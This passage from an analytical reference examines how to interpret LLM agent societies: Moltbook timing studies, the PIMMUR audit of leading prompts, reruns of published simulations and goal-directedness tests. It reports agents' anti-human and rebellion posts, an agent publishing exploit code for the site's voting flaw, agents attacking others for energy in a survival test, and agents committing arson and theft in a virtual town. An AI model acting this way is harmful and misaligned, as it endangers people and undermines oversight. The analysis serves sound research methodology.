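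People could also post without using a model. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* reports a security researcher's claim that anyone with an access key could post directly to the site. According to Euronews (2026), Peter Girnus, an American product manager, claims he posed as an agent and wrote a viral manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans".

### Measuring the gaps between posts

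Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to look for human involvement. An agent that posts when its scheduler wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. Li measured how uneven each agent's timing was with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours. The average is 4 hours and every gap is 1 hour away from it, so the standard deviation is 1 and the coefficient of variation is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Another agent leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 hours, which average 3. The squared distances from the average are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 64, and their mean is 16, so the standard deviation is √16 = 4 and the coefficient is 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33.

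Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and agents scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 55,932 agents active over fourteen days, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Among those, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

Li then searched for the first post on each of six viral themes and compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of the site.

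| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post | Drop in prevalence after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
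| Talk of "my human" | No score | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | No score | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six viral themes came from a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence that people had a special role in starting them. Only four of the first posters had scores, and 15.3% of scored agents counted as autonomous. If we picked four scored agents at random, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none were autonomous.

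### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li's main check on the method was a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects some subjects differently from others. A security breach took Moltbook offline on January 31. When it came back on February 3, every agent's login had stopped working, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected this to separate agents that depended on people from agents that ran by themselves.

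In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports that 47.9% of agents looked autonomous in the days after the restart, up from 9.2% before the shutdown, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did. Li treats both patterns as support for the method, although the explanations contradict each other.

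The first pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention. That owner might have been writing the agent's posts or just enjoying them as a reader.

The themes' decline also has several possible causes. Hostile content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which fits Li's view that people had been keeping it going. But all six themes declined, including talk of "my human", a theme Li attributes to the site's instructions. Some agents never returned and advertisers came back quickly, which could also have reduced the themes' share of posts, and the jokes may have lost their appeal.

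The shutdown may have distorted the scores it was meant to check. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours but can't post for 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown. Its gaps might be 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours. These are four times the irregular agent's gaps in the example above, so the coefficient is again 1.33, and this perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced under Li's method. The coefficient stays above 1 with as many as 76 four-hour gaps, more than would fit into the fourteen days. Li reports removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. The dates and times in the paper put the shutdown at about 68 hours, which would make the distortion worse.

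### Automated agents with irregular timing

Later studies found many agents that posted irregularly but were plainly automated. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of a 40-day period. They found that 99 had irregular timing, with coefficients well above 0.7. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person. Software often works in bursts separated by long pauses, which produce a high coefficient. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li used only posts, so their finding doesn't directly overturn Li's figures, but it does show that a high coefficient can come from a script as well as from a person.

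They also found that on February 5, in the middle of Li's study, Moltbook shortened the recommended interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that followed the recommendation both before and after the change could have looked erratic for that reason alone.

Lewis makes the same criticism, arguing that irregular posting can't establish human authorship, even though regular posting can establish automation. An agent may also start running because another agent mentioned it, or stop because its owner closed a laptop or ran out of credit. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that activity peaked during American and European business hours and took this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. Agents running automatically on computers that people switch off at night would produce a similar pattern.

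Li describes the first post about consciousness, which discussed error correction in several fields, as consistent with careful human composition. That description matches a post by an agent called Dominus. Lewis found that Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment on the night of that post. Software must have sent those comments, though Dominus's owner could still have told it to write about consciousness.

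A person can also trigger a post without choosing what it says. An agent called S1nth reported that its owner had told it to "go post" while the owner scrolled through a phone. S1nth then wrote about existential spirals and having been alive for four hours. If its account is accurate, the owner chose when it posted, and the theme came from the model, its files or the posts it had just read.

If irregular timing meant that people were writing the posts, those posts should also show other signs of human direction. Li looked for three: advertising, reports of finished tasks and forced talk about being an AI. Their association with timing was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than chance would produce. Li suggests that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That is possible, but we would see the same result if timing revealed little about who chose the words. In a separate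 analysis, Li found that repetitive spam came mostly from irregular accounts, although scripts produce spam too. Li acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted on which to test the method.

### Hidden sources of plot

Regular timing doesn't rule out a plot written by a human either. An owner could write "you are the prophet of a new faith" in SOUL.md, leave the agent alone for a week and get scripture every four hours. Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous, and in one sense it would be, but its religion would come from an instruction. Similarly, priests in *Project Sid* spread Pastafarianism because their prompts told them to convert others. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent that talked like a pirate and another that played a rabbi, and assumes their owners had given them "a dumb prompt".

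The origin of Crustafarianism is disputed. The founding agent's owner says the religion organized itself "while I slept", but Astral Codex Ten suggests that a human helped, because agents of the time rarely sustained a project for more than a few hours. An agent could have produced the imagery without human help, since the names of the site, Moltbook, and the program it ran on, OpenClaw, already put molting and claws in its prompt. Models with no task also drift toward spiritual language, as the conversations between copies of Claude showed.

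Agents can also become hostile to humans without being asked to. In 2024, Lewis created a character on Butterflies, an app for social-media bots, and designed it to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. Within hours it was playing a malevolent AI that wanted to destroy cities with drones. This is one informal trial on an old system, but it looks like story completion, since Lewis had asked for a philosopher. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research that found that Moltbook's agents tend more broadly to drift from their assigned roles toward behavior common in their training data.

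Changes to Moltbook's instructions help separate these influences better than timing does. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the instruction files with the agents' behavior. Around March 1, Moltbook added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Agents had mostly ignored a general suggestion to upvote good comments, but upvotes on comments rose by about 11% when it became an explicit step. Other habits, such as flattery and describing themselves in similar terms, survived all six changes the researchers identified, so they attribute these habits to the models. But none of the changes included an instruction to stop discussing consciousness or rebellion, so the source of those themes remains unclear.

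What the agents did after posting could help show whether they had a goal of rebelling or were acting out a story. Astral Codex Ten proposes looking for real causes and real effects, such as whether an owner's work stops on the Sabbath when the agent's religion forbids using tools that day. Three agents planned to strike on March 1 by switching to open-source models for 24 hours. If they announced the strike but didn't carry it out, that would suggest they were only role-playing, as with the unpaid bribes in the virtual town.

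### Twenty-one friendly posts for each hostile one

Hostile posts were rare, whatever their source. In a study presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts from Moltbook's first nine days for keywords. They counted 13,644 posts friendly to humans and 646 hostile ones, a ratio of 21 to 1. The hostile posts, which they describe as often satirical, made up 0.47% of the total, close to Li's figure for the days before the shutdown.

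Keyword searches can misclassify jokes and quotations, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues labeled 17.3% of posts and comments "manipulative", but that category includes flattery, fear appeals and demands for obedience as well as hostility to humans. The friendly majority isn't good evidence of what agents want either, because the site suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, and their models had been trained as helpful assistants.

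The site's rankings gave a very different impression, with rebellion at the top. The highest-scoring post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for each of the 27,269 agents in the study. The next three urged agents to awaken or break free, and came from EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, accounts that Li links to a single bot farm. These vote counts could not reflect the agents' views, and one agent had even published working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system.

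People then chose which posts to share as screenshots. If they were 100 times as likely to share a hostile post as any other, the 646 hostile posts would count as much as 64,600 ordinary ones, and about 32% of the screenshots would show hostility to humans, even though only one post in 213 did. The factor of 100 is invented, but people are much more likely to share a manifesto called "TOTAL PURGE" by an agent named "evil" than an agent's account of sorting its owner's email. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on the site.

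## Published simulations rerun without leading prompts

If a Moltbook owner describes an agent as a prophet in its personality file, the agent will probably produce prophecies. Researchers can script their agents in the same way, often without noticing. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulations in which language models stand in for people, estimates how common this is. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers. The auditors also reran five of the experiments without the parts of the design that steered agents toward a particular result.

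The name stands for six principles. The table shows how many studies satisfied each one, both overall and among open-ended agent societies, the category that includes Smallville and Moltbook.

| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Open-ended societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% | 100% |
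| Memory | Agents keep and update a record between rounds | 83.5% | 100% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents toward the expected result | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% | 87.5% |
| Realism | Researchers check claims about people against data on people | 36.1% | 0% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies satisfied all six. These rates are probably too high, because they leave out studies whose papers gave too little information to judge.

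The last column covers only ten studies. Its percentages suggest the auditors could judge the prompts of just eight, since 37.5% is three of eight and 87.5% is seven of eight. One more study either way would move these figures by 12.5 points, so they can't support a comparison with other kinds of simulation. The zero for realism is unsurprising, because researchers usually run these simulated towns to see what happens, not to match data on real towns.

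Some researchers have begun to apply the principles to their own work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation with AI providers, a regulator and media coverage, and includes a check of it against all six principles. For example, the providers' prompts have no section on the regulator's interventions, so a provider learns of an intervention only through its effects.

### Prompts that steer the result

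An instruction violates minimal control if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behavior would probably disappear. In a study of rumors, telling agents to interact with neighbors is acceptable because nothing can spread otherwise, but telling them to act skeptically is not. Whether an instruction is acceptable also depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of cooperation, but not a study of how selfish people cooperate. In the virtual town, the arson tool's line about revenge would probably violate minimal control, since the tool works without it.

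The auditors gave six models the prompts and goal of each of 576 studies, and asked whether the wording steered agents toward that goal. They used this method because they could not rerun the studies with sentences removed. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes these prompts as imposing constraints that "pre-determined the outcome". The models' answers don't support a claim that strong, because a prompt can make a result more likely without guaranteeing it.

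The model judges also disagreed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged about 27% of prompts and GPT-5.6 Terra 72%. On 33 simulations that people also judged, agreement between the models and the human judges averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models tended to flag personality traits, which the human judges accepted as a normal way to make agents differ. The true share of leading prompts may therefore be somewhat below half, but it is clearly not small.

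### Recognizing the experiment

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people. Participants may guess what an experiment is about from cues called demand characteristics, then change their behavior to fit the guess. The psychiatrist Martin Orne pioneered the study of these cues. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites his 1959 hypnosis experiment, in which the effect appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. The auditors also compare models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

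Language models are trained on descriptions of the classic experiments, so they may recognize one from its prompt. To measure this, the auditors showed six recent models each study's instructions, told them to forget those instructions, and asked what the user was studying. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. They did best on strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, at about 84%. In an earlier review of 39 papers, older models recognized 50.8%. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve, which is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of papers, so newer models may not account for the whole increase.

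Models resemble human participants in that both have background knowledge and can pick up cues, but they may differ in motive. A person who guesses the hypothesis still needs a reason to go along with it, such as wanting to help the researcher or make a good impression. A model may not need one, because the textbook result is the usual continuation of a prompt that reads like a textbook experiment. But a model trained to please its users might also have a goal of giving the researcher the expected result, so showing that a model recognized the experiment isn't enough to favor story completion over outcome pursuit.

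A correct guess also doesn't prove that the knowledge affected the model's behavior. The auditors asked the models whether the setup replicated a known experiment, which hinted that there was something to guess. An agent in a simulation gets no such hint. It might never think of the experiment, or it might recognize the setup and act as it would have anyway. The models that took the recognition test were also newer than those in the reruns, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B.

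The test can miss the most important kind of recognition in simulations of open-ended societies. Seven of the eight passed, perhaps because these simulations have no single phenomenon for a model to name. An agent in one of them could fail to name any experiment and still recognize that it is in a revenge plot.

### Five reruns

In the main results of the five reruns reported in *The PIMMUR Principles*, belief in fake news, social balance and herding all weakened but did not disappear overall. The telephone game came closest to a reversal, and the pattern of social network growth survived. These results are less dramatic than the paper's claim that collective behavior often vanishes or reverses when researchers follow its principles. The auditors chose studies that had released complete code and violated either minimal control or unawareness, so we can't infer from these five what share of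 the other studies would hold up.

*From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024) simulated the spread of fake news and reported patterns that matched real-world observations. Its prompt included the sentence "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency." In the rerun, two of 30 agents started with a false story, and the group discussed it for 20 rounds. At the end, 56% of agents believed the story when the prompt included the sentence, compared with 33% when it didn't. A gap of 16 percentage points remained when the auditors reworded the prompts.

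This is good evidence of instruction-following. The agents had also repeated the leading sentence in their reasoning before endorsing the story. Without that sentence, they often asked for "independent verification", which is also what we would expect a careful AI assistant to write. Removing it may therefore have left the agents closer to the model's default persona, which isn't necessarily closer to how people behave.

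The social balance experiment tests an old theory of social balance, in which the friend of a friend is a friend and the enemy of an enemy is a friend. In *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) started three agents from each of the 64 possible combinations of likes and dislikes. The agents learned how the others felt and updated their own feelings ten times. All three models tested reached balance in some runs. The Llama 3 models sometimes justified their choices with the term "cognitive dissonance", which the theory uses to explain why people change relationships that break these rules, so the models had probably learned the theory in training.

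In the rerun, the auditors gave Llama 3 70B agents personalities and made them work out one another's feelings from conversation. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Changing only the interaction made almost no difference. A variant that added personalities lowered the share by 14 points, and one that added unawareness lowered it by 26. The auditors conclude that the agents had been acting out a theory they recognized.

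But the change that hid the theory also hid which acquaintances were enemies. An agent that doesn't know two of its acquaintances are enemies has no reason to choose between them, whether or not it has heard of the theory. Telling it that Ben refuses to sit next to Carla would keep the information without the textbook wording. The auditors do have some evidence for their interpretation, because agents that noticed two of their friends were enemies typically kept both friendships.

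Some balance also remained. Only 5 of the 64 combinations (7.8%) meet Cisneros-Velarde's definition of balance, so 34.4% is well above chance if the auditors counted the same way. But agents that are friendly to everyone would also produce balanced groups.

The original results were also very sensitive to wording, and changing a single word can evidently affect them more than the whole redesign did. With Llama 3 70B and the same update method, Cisneros-Velarde found balance in 77% of runs when the prompt described a "relationship", 100% for an "appraisal" and 19% for an "opinion". The auditors' prompt asks about opinions, yet their baseline was 60.7%.

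The telephone game tests how a message changes as it passes from one person to the next. Liu, Zhang and colleagues simulated it in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), as part of a broader comparison between the biases of models and people. Their prompt told each agent to pass the message on in its own words "as accurately as possible." When the auditors removed this phrase, messages changed faster along chains of 15 agents. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, similarity to the original fell by about 0.011 more per pass, or roughly 0.15 more over the whole chain.

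The auditors also tried asking the agents to pass on the message "as inaccurately as possible". The results did not differ significantly from those of the neutral version (P = 0.079), which is only weak evidence that the two behave alike. The rerun does show that some of the original accuracy came from the request for accuracy. The agents pursued that goal with some success, so their accuracy was real, but it was a poor guide to how they pass on messages when nobody asks for accuracy.

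*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) measured how often a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question after seeing its peers' answers. When a peer gave the answer the model had ranked second, it switched 48% of the time. It switched most readily when it was unsure and the peer seemed confident. In the auditors' version, peers argued for an answer in conversation instead of having their answers shown in a list. Across 2,152 questions, the odds of switching were 1.54 times as high in the original design as in the auditors' version. For example, if 30% of agents switched after a conversation, about 40% would switch after reading a list.

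The auditors suspect that models associated the list with classic conformity experiments. But a list also shows what others think more clearly than a conversation does, so an agent aiming only for the right answer might switch more often too. Cho and colleagues also wrote largely about designing groups of AI agents that work well together. For that purpose, it is useful to know that a list of answers sways a model, even if people would react differently.

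The last rerun concerned how social networks grow. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, had agents join a network one at a time. Each newcomer saw the members' names and numbers of friends, then chose whom to connect with. At first, a few members got nearly all the connections, partly because GPT-3.5 preferred some of the random three-character names. After the researchers shuffled the names at every step, the network looked more like a real one:

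share of members with k friends ∝ 1 / k^α

Here α was about 1.93, so having ten times as many friends was about 85 times as rare (10^1.93).

In the auditors' version, newcomers couldn't see how many friends anyone had. They chatted with every member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and chose up to three. In networks of 300 agents, α was 2.13, compared with 1.90 for the original design, a difference well within the margin of error. De Marzo and colleagues had attributed the pattern to a preference for popular members, but it persisted when nobody could see who was popular, so it must have had a different cause in the rerun. Some personalities may have made better impressions. A similar pattern also appeared in the original study when agents saw only names and chose the ones they liked, so the shape of a network is weak evidence of why its members connected.

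### A fight over energy

The auditors also criticize a study that they did not rerun. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a version of Sugarscape with language-model agents. Sugarscape is a well-known simulation from 1996 in which simple programmed agents compete for resources on a grid. In the 2025 version, agents use up energy every turn, gain 50 units from each energy source they reach, and die when they run out. They can share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it has. The prompt includes these rules but no goal, not even survival.

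When resources were plentiful, agents reproduced and often shared. To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy source. They repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps, either by a safe route or through poison that they said would soon kill it.

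| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked, with the game sentence | Went for the treasure, safe route | Went for the treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
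| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the results to a survival instinct learned from human writing. A single instinct should show up in both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison and never attacked. Turning back from the poison isn't clear evidence of self-preservation either, because an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure.

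*The PIMMUR Principles* gives the study as an example of a setup so famous that models can easily infer what it is testing. This objection carries less weight than it seems to, because the auditors are mainly concerned with claims about human society. They exempt research that only asks how a group of machines behaves, and give Sugarscape as an example. Masumori and Ikegami ask how AI agents behave when their survival is at stake. Killing is still part of that behavior if an agent does it because it recognizes Sugarscape, although recognition would change how we should expect the agent to behave in an unfamiliar setting.

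Recognizing Sugarscape can't by itself explain behavior that changes with scarcity. The basic rules in the prompt were the same whether energy was plentiful or absent, so a model could recognize Sugarscape in both cases. Recognition also can't explain why five of the eight models never attacked in the scarcity test, unless only the other three recognized the setup. But a model could be continuing a more general story about scarcity, such as one where castaways share their food while it lasts and turn on one another when it runs out. An agent acting out that story would change its behavior with scarcity, just as an agent trying to survive would. The comparison also isn't a clean test of scarcity, because the simulations with plentiful energy had many more agents and ran much longer.

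The game sentence provides better evidence, but still not much. With it, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six, a difference that would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami see this as a sign that its aggression reflected a real survival instinct. If GPT-4o had been attacking because it recognized a simulation, telling it that it was in one should not have reduced its attacks. However, the sentence also lowers the stakes, since losing a game is not the same as dying, and it had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

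Changing what an attack achieves would be more informative. If a dead agent's energy disappeared instead of passing to its killer, an agent trying to survive would have little reason to attack, while one acting out a desperate struggle might attack anyway. Describing the agents as warehouse robots that share battery power, while keeping the numbers the same, would show how much the attacks depend on a recognizable fight for survival.

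## Controls for interpreting a long simulation

*The PIMMUR Principles* repaired other researchers' simulations after they were published. Anyone planning a new simulation can build in the same protections from the start. Many take only careful editing of what the agents read, but separating the effect of the story from the effect of the payoff requires running the simulation many times.

### Cues in the opening text

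An experimenter should begin by listing every genre cue the agents could meet. Cues can appear in the opening prompt, the role descriptions and the tool descriptions, and in text the program adds during the run. In the virtual town where arson and a vote for self-deletion occurred, Akkil and colleagues gave each agent a "Soul" section for its deepest convictions, which overrides everything else in the prompt. An agent that wrote a vow of revenge there on the second day would read it again on every later turn. Some cues are part of how a tool works. In the same town, after an agent steals, it automatically runs home to hide. Two people who don't know the hypothesis should make the list separately and compare results. The list shows which sentences to change, but it rules nothing out by itself and will miss words that suggest a story only to the model.

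The next step is to reword the tools neutrally without changing their effects. The arson tool could become a command that closes a building for four hours, forces everyone out and counts as a serious crime. If agents keep using it at the same rate, the dramatic wording was not causing the fires. If they stop, the wording mattered, but the agents may have taken it as a stage direction, as a hint about what the experimenter wanted, or as information about the harm a fire does. Removing one piece of the wording at a time is safer, starting with the clause about characters driven to revenge or chaos, because it doesn't describe what a fire does.

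A larger change is to replace the whole setting while keeping the payoffs fixed, as in the matched investigation games. The town might become a research station with the same map, rules and rewards. If the agents still commit crimes there, the crimes do not depend on small-town drama, though they could still depend on a plot that fits both places, such as a feud over supplies.

The experimenter also needs to know how much behavior shifts after a change that should not matter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on navigating text mazes. Rotating or mirroring each maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. An equivalent test in a simulated town would mirror the map or shuffle the list of tools. If crime changes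 as much after the map is mirrored as after the story is replaced, the experiment has not shown a story effect.

Names need controls too. The virtual town's prompt included the model's name, and hiding it stops Grok from playing the character people associate with Grok. Running each model under every name, in separate runs, also measures how much the name affects behavior, but four models require 16 versions of the town. Neither method stops a model from recognizing its own style in its earlier messages. Character names can also affect behavior, as in Anthropic's sabotage test, so an experimenter should use several sets of them.

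### What builds up during a run

Removing the virtual town's daily newspaper takes away a shared story, but also facts that agents may need, such as which buildings have burned. Replacing the newspaper with a plain table of the same events makes for a fairer comparison. The agents' diaries can likewise be replaced with the separate timestamped record that the program keeps of what each agent did and heard. If crime falls after these changes, the narration was contributing to it. The agents can still tell one another stories in conversation, which experimenters can't remove without ending the society. Live news and internet access also bring in outside stories. Akkil and colleagues note that experimenters can switch these off, which also makes repeated runs easier to compare.

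On Moltbook, outsiders had to guess from the timing of posts whether people were prompting the agents. The operator of a sandbox can log every human message and every edit to an agent's files. A complete log rules out hidden prompting during the run, but an idea that seems to come from the model may still have been written into the setup by a person.

The experimenter should count events from the system's records, not from what agents say happened. In the mixed town, the agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux. The Town Hall Administrator, also a language model, wrongly set the proposal's official status to "implemented", and two agents published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared on the town's roster.

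Automated classifiers make similar mistakes. The classifier that Akkil and colleagues used to look for lies flagged 600 violations of all kinds in the mixed town, whereas the log of tool calls contained 237 successful crimes. The larger figure includes lies, which don't show up in the log, but the classifier also counted failed attempts and later mentions of the same crime. Good records show whether a fire happened, but not why the agent set it.

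### Two tests from animal learning

Psychologists have a similar problem with rats, since a rat that presses a lever for food may want the food or may press out of habit. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others developed two tests to tell these apart. The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes them.

Outcome devaluation changes what a reward is worth. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much of one reward as it wants and offers it both actions again. A goal-directed rat performs the action that earned that reward less often. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that the experimenter withholds both rewards during this test because a rat that received them could learn the new value from experience.

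A full stomach might make an animal less active in general, so the experiment needs a comparison. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had pressed a lever for a flavored drink got free access to either that flavor or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had worked for than after drinking the other one, so the drop depended on the particular reward.

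Contingency degradation keeps the reward's value the same but makes the reward independent of the action. A rat that has been pressing a lever for pellets now receives them whether or not it presses. A goal-directed rat presses less, because pressing no longer gets it extra pellets.

Both tests can work in a sandbox, and the virtual town has two crimes with different rewards. Theft brings in credits for recharging, and a punch restores Influence. To devalue credits, the experimenter could pause the town, copy it, and announce in one copy that recharging is now free. If agents steal to stay alive, thefts should fall in that copy and punches should not. If both fall, the announcement may have calmed the agents in general. To match the animal test, the experimenter should count only each agent's first opportunity to steal after the announcement, before the agent sees what the theft brings.

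If thefts don't fall, the agents may be acting out a story, or they may still value the credits. The town's prompt lists credits under the heading "Currency and Social Standing", so agents may want them for status even when energy is free. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a devaluation that is too weak makes goal-directed actions look like habits. One check is whether agents still ask their neighbors for gifts of credits, which would mean the credits have not lost their value.

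An agent may also have forgotten what each action earns. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for rewards they knew were worthless. The patients also knew less than other participants about which response earned which reward. An experimenter can check whether an agent has forgotten by copying it and asking the copy what a theft or a punch would achieve.

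For contingency degradation, the town could restore everyone's Influence every hour, whether or not they had punched anybody. But agents with plenty of Influence may stop wanting more, which would make this a devaluation test instead. A second copy of the town should therefore have the same hourly supply but also let agents gain Influence by punching. Comparing the number of punches in the two copies shows whether agents respond to what a punch achieves.

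Arghal and colleagues ran something close to this test in their mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent picked up the key in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent was mostly goal-directed, since it usually left the useless key alone, but a familiar object could still distract it.

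Neither test is decisive. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that contingency degradation misses habits in people, so a drop in punching would not prove that habit played no part. Devaluation is harder to interpret in language models than in rats because the models were trained on many stories in which a thief loses interest in worthless loot. A model playing a thief would therefore respond to devaluation even if it were only following the story.

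### Scoring goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to turn goal-directedness into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal. For a single choice among n actions, it is:

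score = average of log p(action) − log(1/n)

Here p is the probability that the assumed goal gives to the action the system actually took. To calculate it, they use this formula:

p(action) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the action)

The number β represents how reliably the system picks better actions, and it is set to the value that best predicts the system's behavior. An agent that often makes mistakes can therefore still count as goal-directed. The formula also gives the most random behavior compatible with a given level of success, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal.

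Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess averages ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 if nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets the cheese, which is the idea behind contingency degradation.

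In a town, the score depends on which outcomes the experimenter thinks to include. An agent that burns buildings to delay votes would score low if the experimenter looked only at credits. Any perfectly predictable agent gets the top score if the outcome is its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say there is little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. Calculating the score also requires trying out different behavior in the environment, which the town's owner could do but a reader with only the published logs could not.

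Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address a different problem, which is that an agent may fail because it lacks the skill and not because it lacks the goal. Their measure is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its skills allow − random result)

They told models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong heights. They also tested separately how well each model could estimate the height of a block. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. (These heights are invented.)

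Most models scored below 1 because they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took one per block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring its performance close to what its skills allowed. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal stated in the prompt, so a low score could mean that the model was pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly.

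A well-played character can score as goal-directed on either measure. An actor playing the mouse who goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, because the script calls for a hungry but careless mouse, also scores 0.19. Similarly, a model that plays a greedy safecracker well will choose the actions that bring in money, and the formulas don't measure why it wants money. Repeating the measurement in several stories, such as the heist and the bookkeeping office, would help show whether the goal belongs to the character.

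Looking inside the model does not fully solve this either. Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to read from the model's activations where it placed itself and the goal in the maze. On average, about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right on that internal map, so many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of purpose. But a model playing a character would also need a map, so finding one doesn't show whether the behavior is story-driven or goal-directed. Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing this more directly by removing an internal feature associated with the character and checking whether the behavior remains. That requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

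### A story baseline

To find out whether a simulation's events are simply what the model would write after reading the prompt, the experimenter can give the model the prompt and ask it to write what happens. This procedure could be called a story baseline. It is this reference's own proposal, and no published simulation seems to have used it.

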